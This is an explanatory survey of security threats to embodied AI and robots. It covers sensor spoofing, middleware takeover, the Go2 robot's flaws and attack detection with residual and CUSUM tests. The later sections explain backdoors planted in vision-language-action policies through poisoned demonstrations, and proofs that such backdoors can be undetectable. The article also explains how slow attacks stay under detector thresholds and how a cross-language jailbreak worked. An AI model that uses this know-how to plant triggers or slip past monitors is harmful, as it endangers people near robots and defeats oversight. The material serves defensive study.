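# Security threats to embodied AI and robotic systems: detectability, dual use and degradation

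## Embodied AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

An embodied AI system is a machine that uses learned models to turn sensor readings into physical action. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and robot dogs that take spoken instructions. A factory arm that repeats a fixed programme is a robot but not an embodied AI system. Unlike a chatbot, these systems work in a closed loop, in which each movement changes what the sensors pick up and the new readings shape the next movement. A wrong value in this loop can reach a motor without any human involvement, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer stays on a screen until a person acts on it.

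People can also deliberately interfere with the loop through the robot's sensors, software or learned model, or through the remote services it depends on.

### One command, four layers

Suppose someone in an office tells a one-armed wheeled robot to "bring the box to the desk". *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety research on embodied AI, divides the equipment that carries out such an order into four layers.

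The order enters at layer 1, the physical interaction layer, which holds the sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level wiring. A microphone picks up the spoken order. Cameras record the room, a LiDAR unit measures distances by timing the return of its laser pulses, and an inertial sensor registers how the base turns and accelerates. The actuators, which produce motion or force (motors and brakes, for example), are not yet involved.

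Layer 2, system and middleware, passes the readings on. It contains the drivers that operate each device, an operating system that runs tasks to strict deadlines, and the middleware, which is the software the robot's programs use to exchange messages. In the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), for example, one program can publish camera images under a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. This lets engineers add a program without changing the existing ones, but it also lets an intruder add one if the middleware does not check identities.

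Layer 3, algorithm and decision, turns the readings into a course of action. Many recent robots do this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. The model links the word "box" to a brown shape by the door and produces a series of movements towards it. A motion controller converts the movements into wheel speeds and joint forces and keeps correcting them as the robot moves. Its commands travel back down through the middleware to the motors, and the camera images change as the robot rolls forward.

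Layer 4, cloud-edge and data, lies mostly outside the building. It covers the computers that train the models, the data that robots send back, and over-the-air updates, which deliver new software through a network. The office robot may have passed the recorded sentence to a remote speech service, and it may be running a model that its maker replaced last week. A change in this layer can alter the behaviour of a fleet (all the robots that share the same services, software or models).

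Feng and colleagues present the four layers as one useful way among several to describe these systems. *SoK* (2022), a systematic study of sensor attacks on cars, drones and other robotic vehicles, uses a shorter loop of perception, planning and control. That loop follows the task closely, but Feng and colleagues object that pipelines of this kind leave out the cloud and the history of the training data. This is a large omission for a machine that downloads part of its behaviour.

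### Accidents and interference

Safety is protection from accidents, and security is protection from deliberate interference. If someone aims timed laser pulses at an office robot's LiDAR, the sensor can report an obstacle where there is only carpet. The robot then brakes hard, and the box it is carrying can slide off its arm onto someone's foot. Feng and colleagues count a LiDAR attack as a security incident because someone intended it, and as a safety incident because it can end in a collision. They add that an accidental reflection can cause the same failure. In both cases the LiDAR measures light that did arrive and the planner stops for an obstacle in its data, so neither is broken.

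The cause of a failure still matters when designing protection against it. Traditional safety engineering deals with random faults, and a spare sensor protects well against those. An attacker can wait until a robot's arm is raised and a person is close, then try again the next day. Two LiDAR units of the same type will rarely break down together, but one person with the right equipment may be able to deceive both. Standards bodies have started to treat safety and security together. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists cybersecurity among the main additions to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, though the new requirements cover security only where it affects the robot's safety.

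### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

No robot is secure against every attacker, so researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in the system's life when the attack occurs.

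*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three terms to describe how much an attacker knows about a robot. A white-box attacker has full access to the system's design and parameters, as anyone does when the maker publishes them. A gray-box attacker has partial access, typically through an external programming interface. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe the results. These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments, because a white-box attack that works for someone with the model's files may be very weak evidence of what a passer-by could do.

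Attackers' reach varies at least as much. A visitor to the office can tape a sign to the wall. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can send the robot messages, and someone with a stolen password at the manufacturer may be able to send every robot an update. Attackers may want to stop the robot, drive it into something, or watch the room through its cameras.

*Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) gives an example of why the analysis should include an attacker's reach. The talking robot's software let anyone who could reach one of its interfaces replace the language model's written instructions without logging in. Web pages from other sites could also reach the function that saves these instructions. The study scores this route as a separate vulnerability because the attacker is in a different position, and a repair that closes one route may leave the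 other open.

### Six kinds of attack

Six terms recur throughout the research.

Sensor spoofing means sending a false physical signal to a sensor, such as laser light aimed at a LiDAR. An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a learned model produce a wrong output. For example, a printed patch on a box might make the model classify the box as something else.

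A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. Robots are in one respect harder to jailbreak than chatbots. Ma, Guo and colleagues observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) that standard text jailbreaks often fail on robots because the harmful text they produce is not a command the robot can execute.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular cue, called the trigger. A robot with a backdoor could deliver boxes correctly in every acceptance test that doesn't include the trigger. In a network takeover, the attacker uses the robot's wireless link, phone app or cloud account to issue commands or change settings, without needing to deceive the model. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a chip, software package, trained model or update before it reaches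 the owner, who then installs it without knowing about the tampering.

These attacks start in different layers and can end in the same place. Feng and colleagues trace three routes, which they present as illustrations and not as a full classification:

- A laser pulse creates a phantom obstacle, and the robot makes an emergency stop.
- An unauthorised program joins the middleware and publishes a false speed command, which pushes a motor past its safe range.
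- A poisoned demonstration enters the training data and leaves a backdoor in the VLA, and the robot moves dangerously when the trigger appears, far in time and distance from the original tampering.

*SoK* defines an "action flow" as any complete path from sensor data to a vehicle's final action. It models these flows and uses the model to identify 77 threats that earlier work had not explored.

In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a review of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that every capability brings its own weaknesses. An attacker can target a face-recognition door lock only through its camera's input. A robot that also plans, remembers and calls software tools can be attacked through its route planner, memory and tools as well.

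### Ten flaws in a robot dog

Most published attacks target a single component, but in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a whole product. They chose the Go2, a mid-priced four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics that universities, start-ups and hobbyists buy. They recorded the Bluetooth traffic during set-up, intercepted network connections, took the phone app apart, tested the cloud service, probed the hardware ports, and put inappropriate requests to the robot's language model in English and Chinese. They found ten vulnerabilities, which they call the "Ten Sins".

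| Part of the robot | Flaws | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control modules | Five: one encryption key for all units; a predictable handshake between app and robot; exposed Wi-Fi credentials; no check of the server's identity; a fixed factory password | Entry to the set-up process, the owner's Wi-Fi network and the robot's operating system |
| Core components | Four: a language model that answers in Chinese what it refuses in English; an app relay that forwards unverified commands; weak proof of ownership when a user claims a robot; the same weakness when a user releases one | Forged motion commands; control of the owner's account |
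| External expansion interfaces | One: open access to the firmware, the stored software that runs the hardware | A full copy of the robot's software, and the power to replace it permanently |

Only one of the ten flaws lies in the AI model, so a model that behaved safely in every language would have fixed only that one. Someone who logs in with the factory password or inserts a forged command into the app's relay bypasses the language model, which therefore has no opportunity to refuse. Similarly, the office robot's VLA might reject an order to ram a colleague, but an intruder on the middleware sends the wheel speeds directly.

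The study provides good evidence that these weaknesses existed, but weaker support for some of its inferences. The jailbreak produced insults and unsuitable role-play. Huang and colleagues infer that a similar jailbreak could lead to dangerous movement in robots that closely link conversation and motion. The paper is also inconsistent about its fifth flaw, which the overview describes as an unsafe Wi-Fi fallback and the detailed section as the factory password. Huang and colleagues believe that the weaknesses reflect problems across the industry, but one robot from one maker cannot establish this. The talking robot whose instructions anyone on the network could rewrite is a second case, from a different product. Two cases are still too few to generalise about the industry, but both systems lacked an ordinary check on the sender's identity, and neither attack needed any advance in AI.

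### Failures between the layers

Ma and colleagues argue that a significant class of failures in embodied AI arises from mismatches between layers that each work correctly. In their view, neither the vulnerabilities of language models nor the older flaws of cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which computers control physical processes, explain these failures. An instruction can make perfect sense and still be physically dangerous. A push that is harmless in one position can topple a shelf in another. Small errors grow as they pass around the control loop, and a series of individually safe steps can end in an unsafe state.

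Their formal sketch has three separate optimisations. Given an instruction x, the language layer chooses the goal g with the highest usefulness, U(g | x). The planner chooses the trajectory τ with the lowest cost, J_plan(τ | g, ŝ), where ŝ is the estimated state of the robot and its surroundings. The controller chooses the motor inputs u with the lowest cost, J_ctrl(u | τ, ŝ), which mostly means following the trajectory closely and stably. None of the three expressions has to include danger to people or property, and each layer receives only what the layer before it passed on.

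Suppose the person in the office had mentioned that the box was full of glasses. The language layer reduces the request to the goal "box on desk", which loses the information about the glasses, and no later layer can recover it. The planner minimises time and chooses a short route over a raised door sill. The controller follows that route to the centimetre, and the glasses break even though every layer met its own target. A check on the controller would not have prevented this, because the controller stayed within all its limits while carrying out a bad plan.

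The survey by Ma and colleagues supports its thesis by showing that a pattern recurs in independent experiments and proposing a mechanism that connects them. It cites EARBench, a test in which planners based on language models produced coherent plans that contained severe physical hazards, and SafeMind, which found safety failures across understanding, planning and execution. However, the survey collects representative studies and does not count failures, so it gives no figure to support the word "significant". Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that the survey does not work out attacks and defences component by component.

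*SoK* (2026), a stricter kind of review, covers the security and privacy of robots that run on large general-purpose models. For each study, it records which component was targeted, at what stage, with what access and to what effect. Studies can then be counted by category, although the counts reflect what researchers chose to study. To test the thesis directly, researchers could verify each layer of one robot separately, run the layers together, and record the failures that remain.

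The Go2 only partly supports the thesis. Its fixed factory password is a defect in a single component. The ownership flaw fits the thesis better, because the cloud server accepts whoever completes the Bluetooth set-up as the owner, and the set-up cannot prove who that person is. The agreement among these works should also carry somewhat less weight, because Yue Zhang of Shandong University co-authored the four-layer survey, the Go2 study and the mismatch paper.

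The Go2 raises three questions that a list of entry points cannot answer. The first is whether anyone can notice an attack, since the controller cannot distinguish a forged motion command in the right format from one sent by the owner. The second is how far someone can use the robot's useful abilities to cause harm, since an intruder who takes it over gets the same legs, cameras, microphone and remote control that the owner bought. The third is whether a robot's protections last as long as the robot, since an encryption key shared by every unit no longer protects any of them once one person extracts it.

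## When a sensor or control attack can be detected

A robot's monitoring software has access only to the commands sent to the motors and the sensor readings that come back, so it can detect an attack on the sensors or controls only through a mismatch between the two. A detector is a program that looks for this mismatch and decides whether to raise an alarm. Small mismatches also occur in normal operation because sensors are noisy and floors are uneven, and a patient attacker can try to stay within that normal range.

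### Comparing readings with a prediction

Most of the theory uses a linear model of the robot:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

Here k is the time step, x(k) is the robot's true state (its position and speed, for example), u(k) is the command and y(k) is the set of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B describes how commands change the state, and C describes which parts of the state the sensors measure. The terms w(k) and v(k) are random disturbances, such as a slippery patch of carpet or jitter in a sensor. Real robots are not linear, but this linear model is often a good approximation over short stretches of motion.

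The software never knows x(k) exactly and works with an estimate, x̂(k). At each step it predicts the new state from the old estimate and the last command, p(k) = Ax̂(k−1) + Bu(k−1). The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − Cp(k)

The estimator then adds part of the residual to the prediction, x̂(k) = p(k) + Kr(k), where K is the gain. With one position sensor and a gain of 0.2, the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading.

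A detector turns the residual into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Noise alone will sometimes push the score past the threshold, so every threshold has a false alarm rate, the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm it causes.

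Whether residuals reveal an attack depends on where in the control loop the attacker intervenes. If someone changes a command between the controller and the wheels, the robot moves differently from the prediction and the residual grows. A forged command that enters earlier, as it could through the Go2's app relay, may also reach the estimator as u(k). The robot then moves as the model predicts, and the residual stays normal. The residual also stays normal when a hidden behaviour in a learned model issues a harmful command that the motors carry out correctly. Residuals show whether the robot moved as commanded, but not who gave the command or whether it was sensible.

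### Tests with and without memory

The most common score is the chi-squared statistic, z(k) = r(k)ᵀΣ⁻¹r(k), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residual in normal operation. With a single sensor, this is the residual divided by its standard deviation, squared. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) describes the standard procedure for setting the alarm threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve and the robot has s sensors, z(k) follows a chi-squared distribution with mean s and variance 2s, so an engineer can choose a false alarm rate and calculate the threshold. For one sensor and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63, which the score exceeds when the residual is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero.

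This test treats each reading separately. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

The allowance b is slightly larger than the normal average of z(k), so in ordinary operation the total S(k) keeps falling back to zero. If z(k) stays slightly above b, the excess accumulates until S(k) passes a threshold, which triggers an alarm and resets the total. Engineers can also run the test on the residual itself, with one total for positive shifts and another for negative ones. Which version they use matters a great deal for slow attacks.

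### A drift of one millimetre per reading

Suppose the office robot measures its position along a corridor ten times a second. Its estimator has a gain of 0.2, and its residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 cm. An attacker then falsifies the position readings, increasing the error by 1 mm with each reading.

The estimate follows the false readings with a small lag. Once the lag is steady, each correction moves the estimate by the extra millimetre on average, so K times the average residual is 1 mm. The average residual is therefore 1 mm / 0.2 = 5 mm, a quarter of a standard deviation. The controller steers by the estimate, so after one minute (600 readings) the robot is about 0.6 m from where it should be.

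A test that checks one reading at a time, set to give false alarms on 1% of readings, now fires on about 1.24% of them. This raises the rate from 6 alarms a minute to 7.4, but the count per minute already varies by about 2.4 either way by chance. An operator watching only the alarm count would need about 12 minutes to see a difference of two standard errors, and by then the robot would be 7 m off.

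Averaging the residuals makes the drift obvious. The mean of 600 independent residuals has a standard error of 2 cm/√600, or 0.82 mm, so a 5 mm shift is about six standard errors. A CUSUM on the signed residual detects the drift sooner. By a standard approximation, a one-sided CUSUM that gives one false alarm an hour and is tuned to exactly this drift detects it after about 20 seconds, when the robot is 0.2 m off. The sign of the residual is essential to both methods. Squaring discards it and raises the average score only from 1 to 1.06, a shift of just 1.1 standard errors over the same 600 readings.

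The attacker can respond by slowing the drift. Keeping the shift in the one-minute average residual below two standard errors, or 1.6 mm, limits the drift to a third of a millimetre per reading and the position error to about 0.2 m per minute. The attacker still risks detection, because a one-minute average set at 1% false alarms would fire in about 28% of minutes. Over an hour, the position error could reach about 12 m. A detector that averaged over the whole hour would limit it to about 1.5 m at the same two standard errors, because the hidden error could then grow only with the square root of time.

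Extending the detector's memory is useful only up to a point, because a detector sensitive enough to find very slow attacks will also respond to ordinary wear. If the robot travels at 1 m/s on wheels that have worn down by 1%, the model overestimates each step by 1 mm and the residual shifts by the same 5 mm.

### Four reasons an attack goes unnoticed

The drift went unnoticed because the single-reading test was a poor choice for detecting it. Other attacks go undetected for different reasons, which require different remedies.

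| Case | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable in principle | All position readings are 30 cm too high from the moment the robot starts, and no other information fixes its position | Another kind of sensor, or a known starting point |
| Stealthy against a given detector | The 1 mm drift, when the detector checks one reading at a time | A detector with memory |
| Detectable but unmonitored | Someone alters the wheel commands, and no software compares the resulting motion with a prediction | Any working detector |
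| Detected too late | The CUSUM alarm sounds after 20 seconds, 0.2 m off course, when the edge of a staircase was 15 cm away | A faster test, a lower speed or more clearance |

An undetectable attack has an exact definition. In the second part of a two-part work, *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), the condition is that two starting states x₁ and x₂ exist for which

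y(x₁, u_K, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is the output of a system that starts at x₁ and suffers the attack u_K, and the right side is the output of an unattacked system that starts at x₂. In the example with the constant offset, an attacked robot at the 2.0 m mark produces the same readings as an unattacked robot at the 2.3 m mark. The readings stay identical wherever the two drive, so no detector can use them to tell which robot is under attack.

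*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only the system's zero dynamics, meaning internal changes that leave every output at zero. For example, if an attack lowers a robot by 30 cm and adds 30 cm to its height reading, the two changes cancel in the output. The result describes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the whole system and its state at all times and has unlimited computing power.

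Their analysis also explains why detectable attacks can go undetected. A static monitor compares readings only with others taken at the same instant. It cannot detect any attack that acts on the system's motion, and false readings that get past it are easy to design. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the state should change, which makes attacks much harder to hide. A robot whose software checks only that its sensors agree at each instant can therefore miss attacks that a dynamic monitor could detect from the same sensors.

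*Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) proves that if the detector knows the initial state completely, the only attacks that remain undetectable are those that don't change the output. If a robot always starts from a charging dock at a known spot, its first reading would reveal the 30 cm offset. An offset that began halfway along the corridor would be just as visible, because the residual would jump by 15 standard deviations.

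These results ignore noise, which can make attacks that are detectable in principle very hard to find. Researchers also define "stealthy" more or less strictly. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (Sui, Mo and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack stealthy if it changes the residual by less than a fixed amount, and strictly stealthy if it does not change the residual at all. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) sets a higher standard, calling an attack stealthy only if no detector could do better than a random guess. The 1 mm drift is stealthy under the looser 2020 definition but not under the 2023 one, because a one-minute average reveals it.

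### When hidden errors grow without limit

A hidden attack matters far less if the error it can cause is small. Sui and colleagues work out when the estimation error can grow without limit while the change in the residual stays under a bound δ. This requires three conditions. The robot's dynamics must contain a direction in which an error does not die away by itself (an eigenvalue of magnitude one or more). An error in that direction must not change the reading of any sensor that the attacker does not control. The attacker must also be able to produce the error from a normal starting state.

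A simple example is a system with two state variables, which behave like the speed and position of a vehicle, and a sensor for each. If the attacker falsifies only the position readings, the hidden error has no limit, because nothing in the physics pulls the vehicle back to a particular position and the uncompromised speed sensor reads the same wherever the vehicle is. Falsifying only the speed readings can do limited damage, because a lasting error in speed would cause a growing error in position, which the uncompromised position sensor would reveal. An attacker who controls both sensors and the motor can make the error grow without changing the residual, the difference between measured and predicted sensor readings.

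When the error is capped, a stricter detector lowers the cap. Sui and colleagues show that the cap is proportional to δ, so a detector that forces the attacker to halve δ also halves the worst possible error. If the error has no cap, a smaller δ only slows its growth. This is the case for the office robot with its one position sensor, which is why its limit was a distance per minute.

Sensor attacks can be harder to detect on machines that are unstable by themselves and rely on a controller for stability. Khazraei and Pajic prove that, for a broad class of such nonlinear systems, an attacker who controls all the sensors and has complete knowledge can cause large deviations that no detector would find. A two-wheeled balancing robot, for example, stays upright only because its controller reacts to sensor readings, so an attacker who controls every reading also controls the balance. Complete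 knowledge is a demanding assumption, however. An attacker with less knowledge must meet further conditions, and how easily the attack can be detected depends on how accurate the attacker's model is.

### Looking for residuals that are not random

An attacker who keeps every residual below the alarm threshold can be detected by the absence of false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of no alarms in 600 readings is about 0.24%, so at 10 readings per second, a minute without an alarm is suspicious. Bonczek and Bezzo call this a zero-alarm attack. In what they call a "hidden attack", alarms continue at the normal rate, so counting them does not reveal the attack. They look instead for other patterns that ordinary noise would not produce.

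*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a detector called CUSIGN, which checks only whether each chi-squared score is above or below a reference value. It keeps a running total, adding one for each score above and subtracting one for each score below, but never going under zero. When the total reaches a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. A second total does the same with the signs reversed, to detect runs of low scores. If scores above and below are equally likely, a total with a threshold of 3 triggers an alarm once every 12 readings on average, and one with a threshold of 9 once every 90. A lasting change in that rate suggests that the scores are no longer random. The detector stores only a few running values, so it suits a small onboard computer.

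CUSIGN would be a weak defence against the 1 mm drift, because its scores are squared, which removes the direction of the error. The drift lifts a score above its normal median on about 51% of readings instead of 50%, while the residual itself is positive on about 60%. Bonczek and Bezzo recommend combining CUSIGN with a CUSUM test, which limits the size of an attack.

Their 2021 detector examines the difference between consecutive scores. In normal operation, this difference averages zero, has a variance of four times the number of sensors, and changes sign at a predictable rate (two-thirds of the time for independent scores). Falsified readings that vary too smoothly or repeat a pattern change these statistics. The same paper describes a worst-case attack that the detector would miss. Such randomness tests fail when an attacker can imitate the expected noise closely, and they need an accurate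 description of that noise. A carpet that makes the wheels slip in a regular rhythm could produce the same patterns as an attack.

Bonczek and Bezzo tested both detectors on a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, comparing the 2021 version with three others. Engineers can fully control the noise in a simulation but not on a real floor, so these tests cannot establish the false alarm rate or the detection delay on a physical robot. The threat has been demonstrated physically, however. Bonczek and Bezzo cite an experiment in which false GPS signals slowly drew a yacht off its intended route.

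*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) relaxes some of the assumptions about noise. Its method compares each new measurement with a weighted average of the most recent ones. It requires only that the noise has a known upper bound and that extreme values are rare, and it assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy. In numerical experiments it performed about as well as an optimal CUSUM test, but its mathematical guarantees are narrower. The guarantee on false alarms covers intermittent attacks, and the guarantee on missed attacks applies only above a certain attack strength. A slow drift that affects every reading is continuous and weak, so the first guarantee doesn't cover it and the second probably doesn't either.

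*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports that five detectors failed to flag an attack that caused a 2.51 m lane departure on a vehicle model. It also reports a speed deviation of about 8 km/h in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real control equipment to a simulated vehicle. A 2.5 m error would be dangerous on a real road because it can put a car in the next lane.

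### Redundancy, authentication, codes and watermarks

Other countermeasures change what the attacker can reach or what the detector can measure, and the most direct is to use redundant sensors. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) cites a method that can reliably estimate a robot's state as long as the attacker controls no more than half of its sensors. But the number of sensors is not enough by itself. The method in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) can guarantee that the hidden error stays bounded only if the uncompromised sensors alone are sufficient to track the state.

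Adding another wheel-speed sensor to the office robot would still let the drift grow without limit, as in the system that Sui and colleagues analysed. A camera that recognises fixed marks on the wall would provide independent information about position. This defence fails if the attacker can also deceive the camera, or if both position estimates depend on the same source. Where there are enough uncompromised sensors, Huisman and colleagues propose redesigning the controller so that it behaves the same in normal operation but limits what a stealthy attacker can do. They demonstrate this in a simulation of four water tanks and assume that the link between the controller and the motors is secure.

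Message authentication attaches a cryptographic proof of origin to each message, so the receiver can reject readings or commands that were inserted or altered in transit. It would stop an intruder on the robot's internal network from adding the millimetre drift to the position messages. It works only if the sender is honest and the key is secret. The Go2's shared encryption key shows how weak that secrecy can be. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that authentication does not help against authorised insiders, citing the Maroochy water breach as an example. It also fails against attacks on the physical process. A LiDAR that measures an attacker's laser pulses will send a false distance in an authentic message.

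Coding the measurements requires less overhead than encrypting everything. In the scheme of Miao and colleagues, the sensors multiply their combined readings by a secret matrix M before sending them, and the receiver multiplies by the inverse, M⁻¹. This recovers genuine readings unchanged, but false data yᵃ added in transit becomes M⁻¹yᵃ, which no longer has the form that kept the residual small. With a suitable matrix, the change in the residual grows without limit, and an ordinary chi-squared detector can find the attack.

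The scheme works only if the attacker does not know M and nobody has tampered with the readings before the sensors encode them, so it does not help against laser pulses or false GPS signals. An attacker who watches the traffic for long enough may be able to estimate M, so Miao and colleagues recommend changing it regularly. M must also mix several readings. With a single position sensor, M is a single number, and decoding turns a slow drift added by the attacker into another slow drift.

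Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to the motor commands and checks that the sensor readings respond to it. It works well against replay attacks, in which someone records normal readings and plays them back later while interfering with the machine. The recorded readings do not respond to the current random signal, so the check detects the replay. Sui and colleagues describe how Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sent the monitoring system data that looked like a recording of normal operation while destroying centrifuges.

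Watermarking relies on the attacker replacing the real readings instead of adding to them. In the drift example, the true position reading still gets through, including the robot's response to the watermark, and the attacker adds the false millimetres to it. Miao and colleagues prove that no added control signal makes a chi-squared test more likely to detect such attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude more generally that their all-knowing attacker can design an undetectable attack without knowing the watermark's random signal. A watermark also makes the robot move slightly when it has no other reason to, which is a problem for an arm that has to hold a glass still.

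## Hidden changes in learned robot policies

Residual tests can confirm that a robot's wheels turned as commanded, but not that the command was right. In a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), the model is the policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into actions. If someone plants a backdoor in the policy before the owner installs it, the owner can test for it but does not know which trigger to include.

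### How a robot's model is made

Few robot owners train a VLA from scratch. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first train the vision and language parts on images, captions and text from the internet. They then fine-tune the model (continue training it on more specific data) using demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out an instruction, often while a person operates it remotely. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. Whoever deploys the robot may then adapt the model to a particular arm or building. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves most of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The finished weights go into a file called a checkpoint.

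Training on demonstrations is a form of imitation. It adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)]

where o_≤t is everything the robot has observed up to time t, l is the instruction, and π_θ is the probability that the model gives to a_t, the action in the demonstration. The formula treats every demonstration as correct, including a malicious one.

An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor at several points. A contributor to a shared collection can add poisoned demonstrations, which pair the trigger with the actions the attacker wants. Someone who controls a download site can swap the checkpoint. Li, Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker can also send poisoned data to a LoRA fine-tuning service, which requires no access to the full model. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter the training data but knows nothing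 about the model trained on it.

The poisoned model can still do its ordinary work because the two lessons rarely conflict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, write the training objective as a sum:

−E_clean[log f_θ(a_c | x_c)] − E_backdoor[log f_θ(a_b | x_b)]

Here f_θ plays the same role as π_θ above. The first term is small when the model takes the normal action a_c on a normal input x_c, and the second is small when it takes the attacker's action a_b on an input x_b that contains the trigger. Because the inputs differ, a large model can learn both behaviors. If the office robot's training data contain a thousand normal deliveries and a few dozen in which the trigger is present and the arm lets go of the box, the robot can learn to deliver boxes normally but drop them when the trigger appears.

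### Four reasons for a dropped box

Finding a box on the floor reveals little about why it fell. The possible causes involve different changes and need different fixes.

| Cause | What has changed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model, before installation | A model from a clean source |
| Adversarial input | Something the robot sees or hears, during operation | Removing the altered input, or a more robust model |
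| Jailbreak | The instruction, worded to get past a refusal | Stronger refusals and independent checks on commands |
| Ordinary failure | Nothing; the model never learned the task well enough | More or better training |

An adversarial input exploits a weakness that an untampered model already has, so the attacker needs no access before the robot arrives. A backdoor requires that early access, but activating it later may take no more skill than making sure the trigger is present.

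Experimenters also struggle to tell why a robot failed. *AttackVLA* notes that when an attack only aims to make the robot fail, a failed run may be due to the attack or to the model's own limitations.

### What 300 successful trials establish

Suppose the owner runs 300 independent deliveries and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. When no trial fails, this bound is about three divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 deliveries without a failure would lower it to about 0.1%.

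This bound holds only for the conditions that the trials sampled. Three hundred runs with the same box in the same corridor on one afternoon are hardly independent, and they provide little evidence about other boxes or corridors. A trigger is an extreme case of an unsampled condition. If it turned up by chance in one delivery in 10,000, the 300 trials would have about a 3% chance of including it. If an attacker chooses a trigger that never turns up by chance, the robot could fail every time the trigger is present and still pass any number of trials of this kind.

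In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that one backdoored model completed 488 of 500 simulated tasks without the trigger and none of 500 with it.

However, poisoning sometimes reduces ordinary performance. In the same study, a cleanly trained model on a physical arm put toy strawberries in a bowl in 26 of 30 attempts, while the poisoned model succeeded in 17 of 30 with no trigger present. On a block-stacking task, the clean model succeeded 30 times and the poisoned model 28. An owner with both models would probably investigate the strawberry result, but an owner with only the poisoned model might attribute the failures to the difficulty of the task.

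### Backdoors that are undetectable in principle

For sensor attacks, "undetectable" meant that an unattacked robot could have produced exactly the same readings. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a definition that depends on computing power. An honest training algorithm produces a classifier h, which sorts inputs into two classes. A malicious one produces another classifier, h̃, and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that h̃ puts in the opposite class:

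h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model can tell h̃ from h, even if the two differ.

Their first proof concerns a black-box auditor, who can run the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message. The classifier's behaviour changes only when the input carries a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. The auditor would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

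The second proof is for a white-box auditor, who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The result for random Fourier features assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The result for single-hidden-layer networks assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which here means finding a faint pattern in noisy data that involves only a few of the many variables.

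*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A robot's VLA has many layers, most of them already trained on internet data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report another weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors, an attacker without the key can outperform one who has it, so the key gives its holder no advantage.

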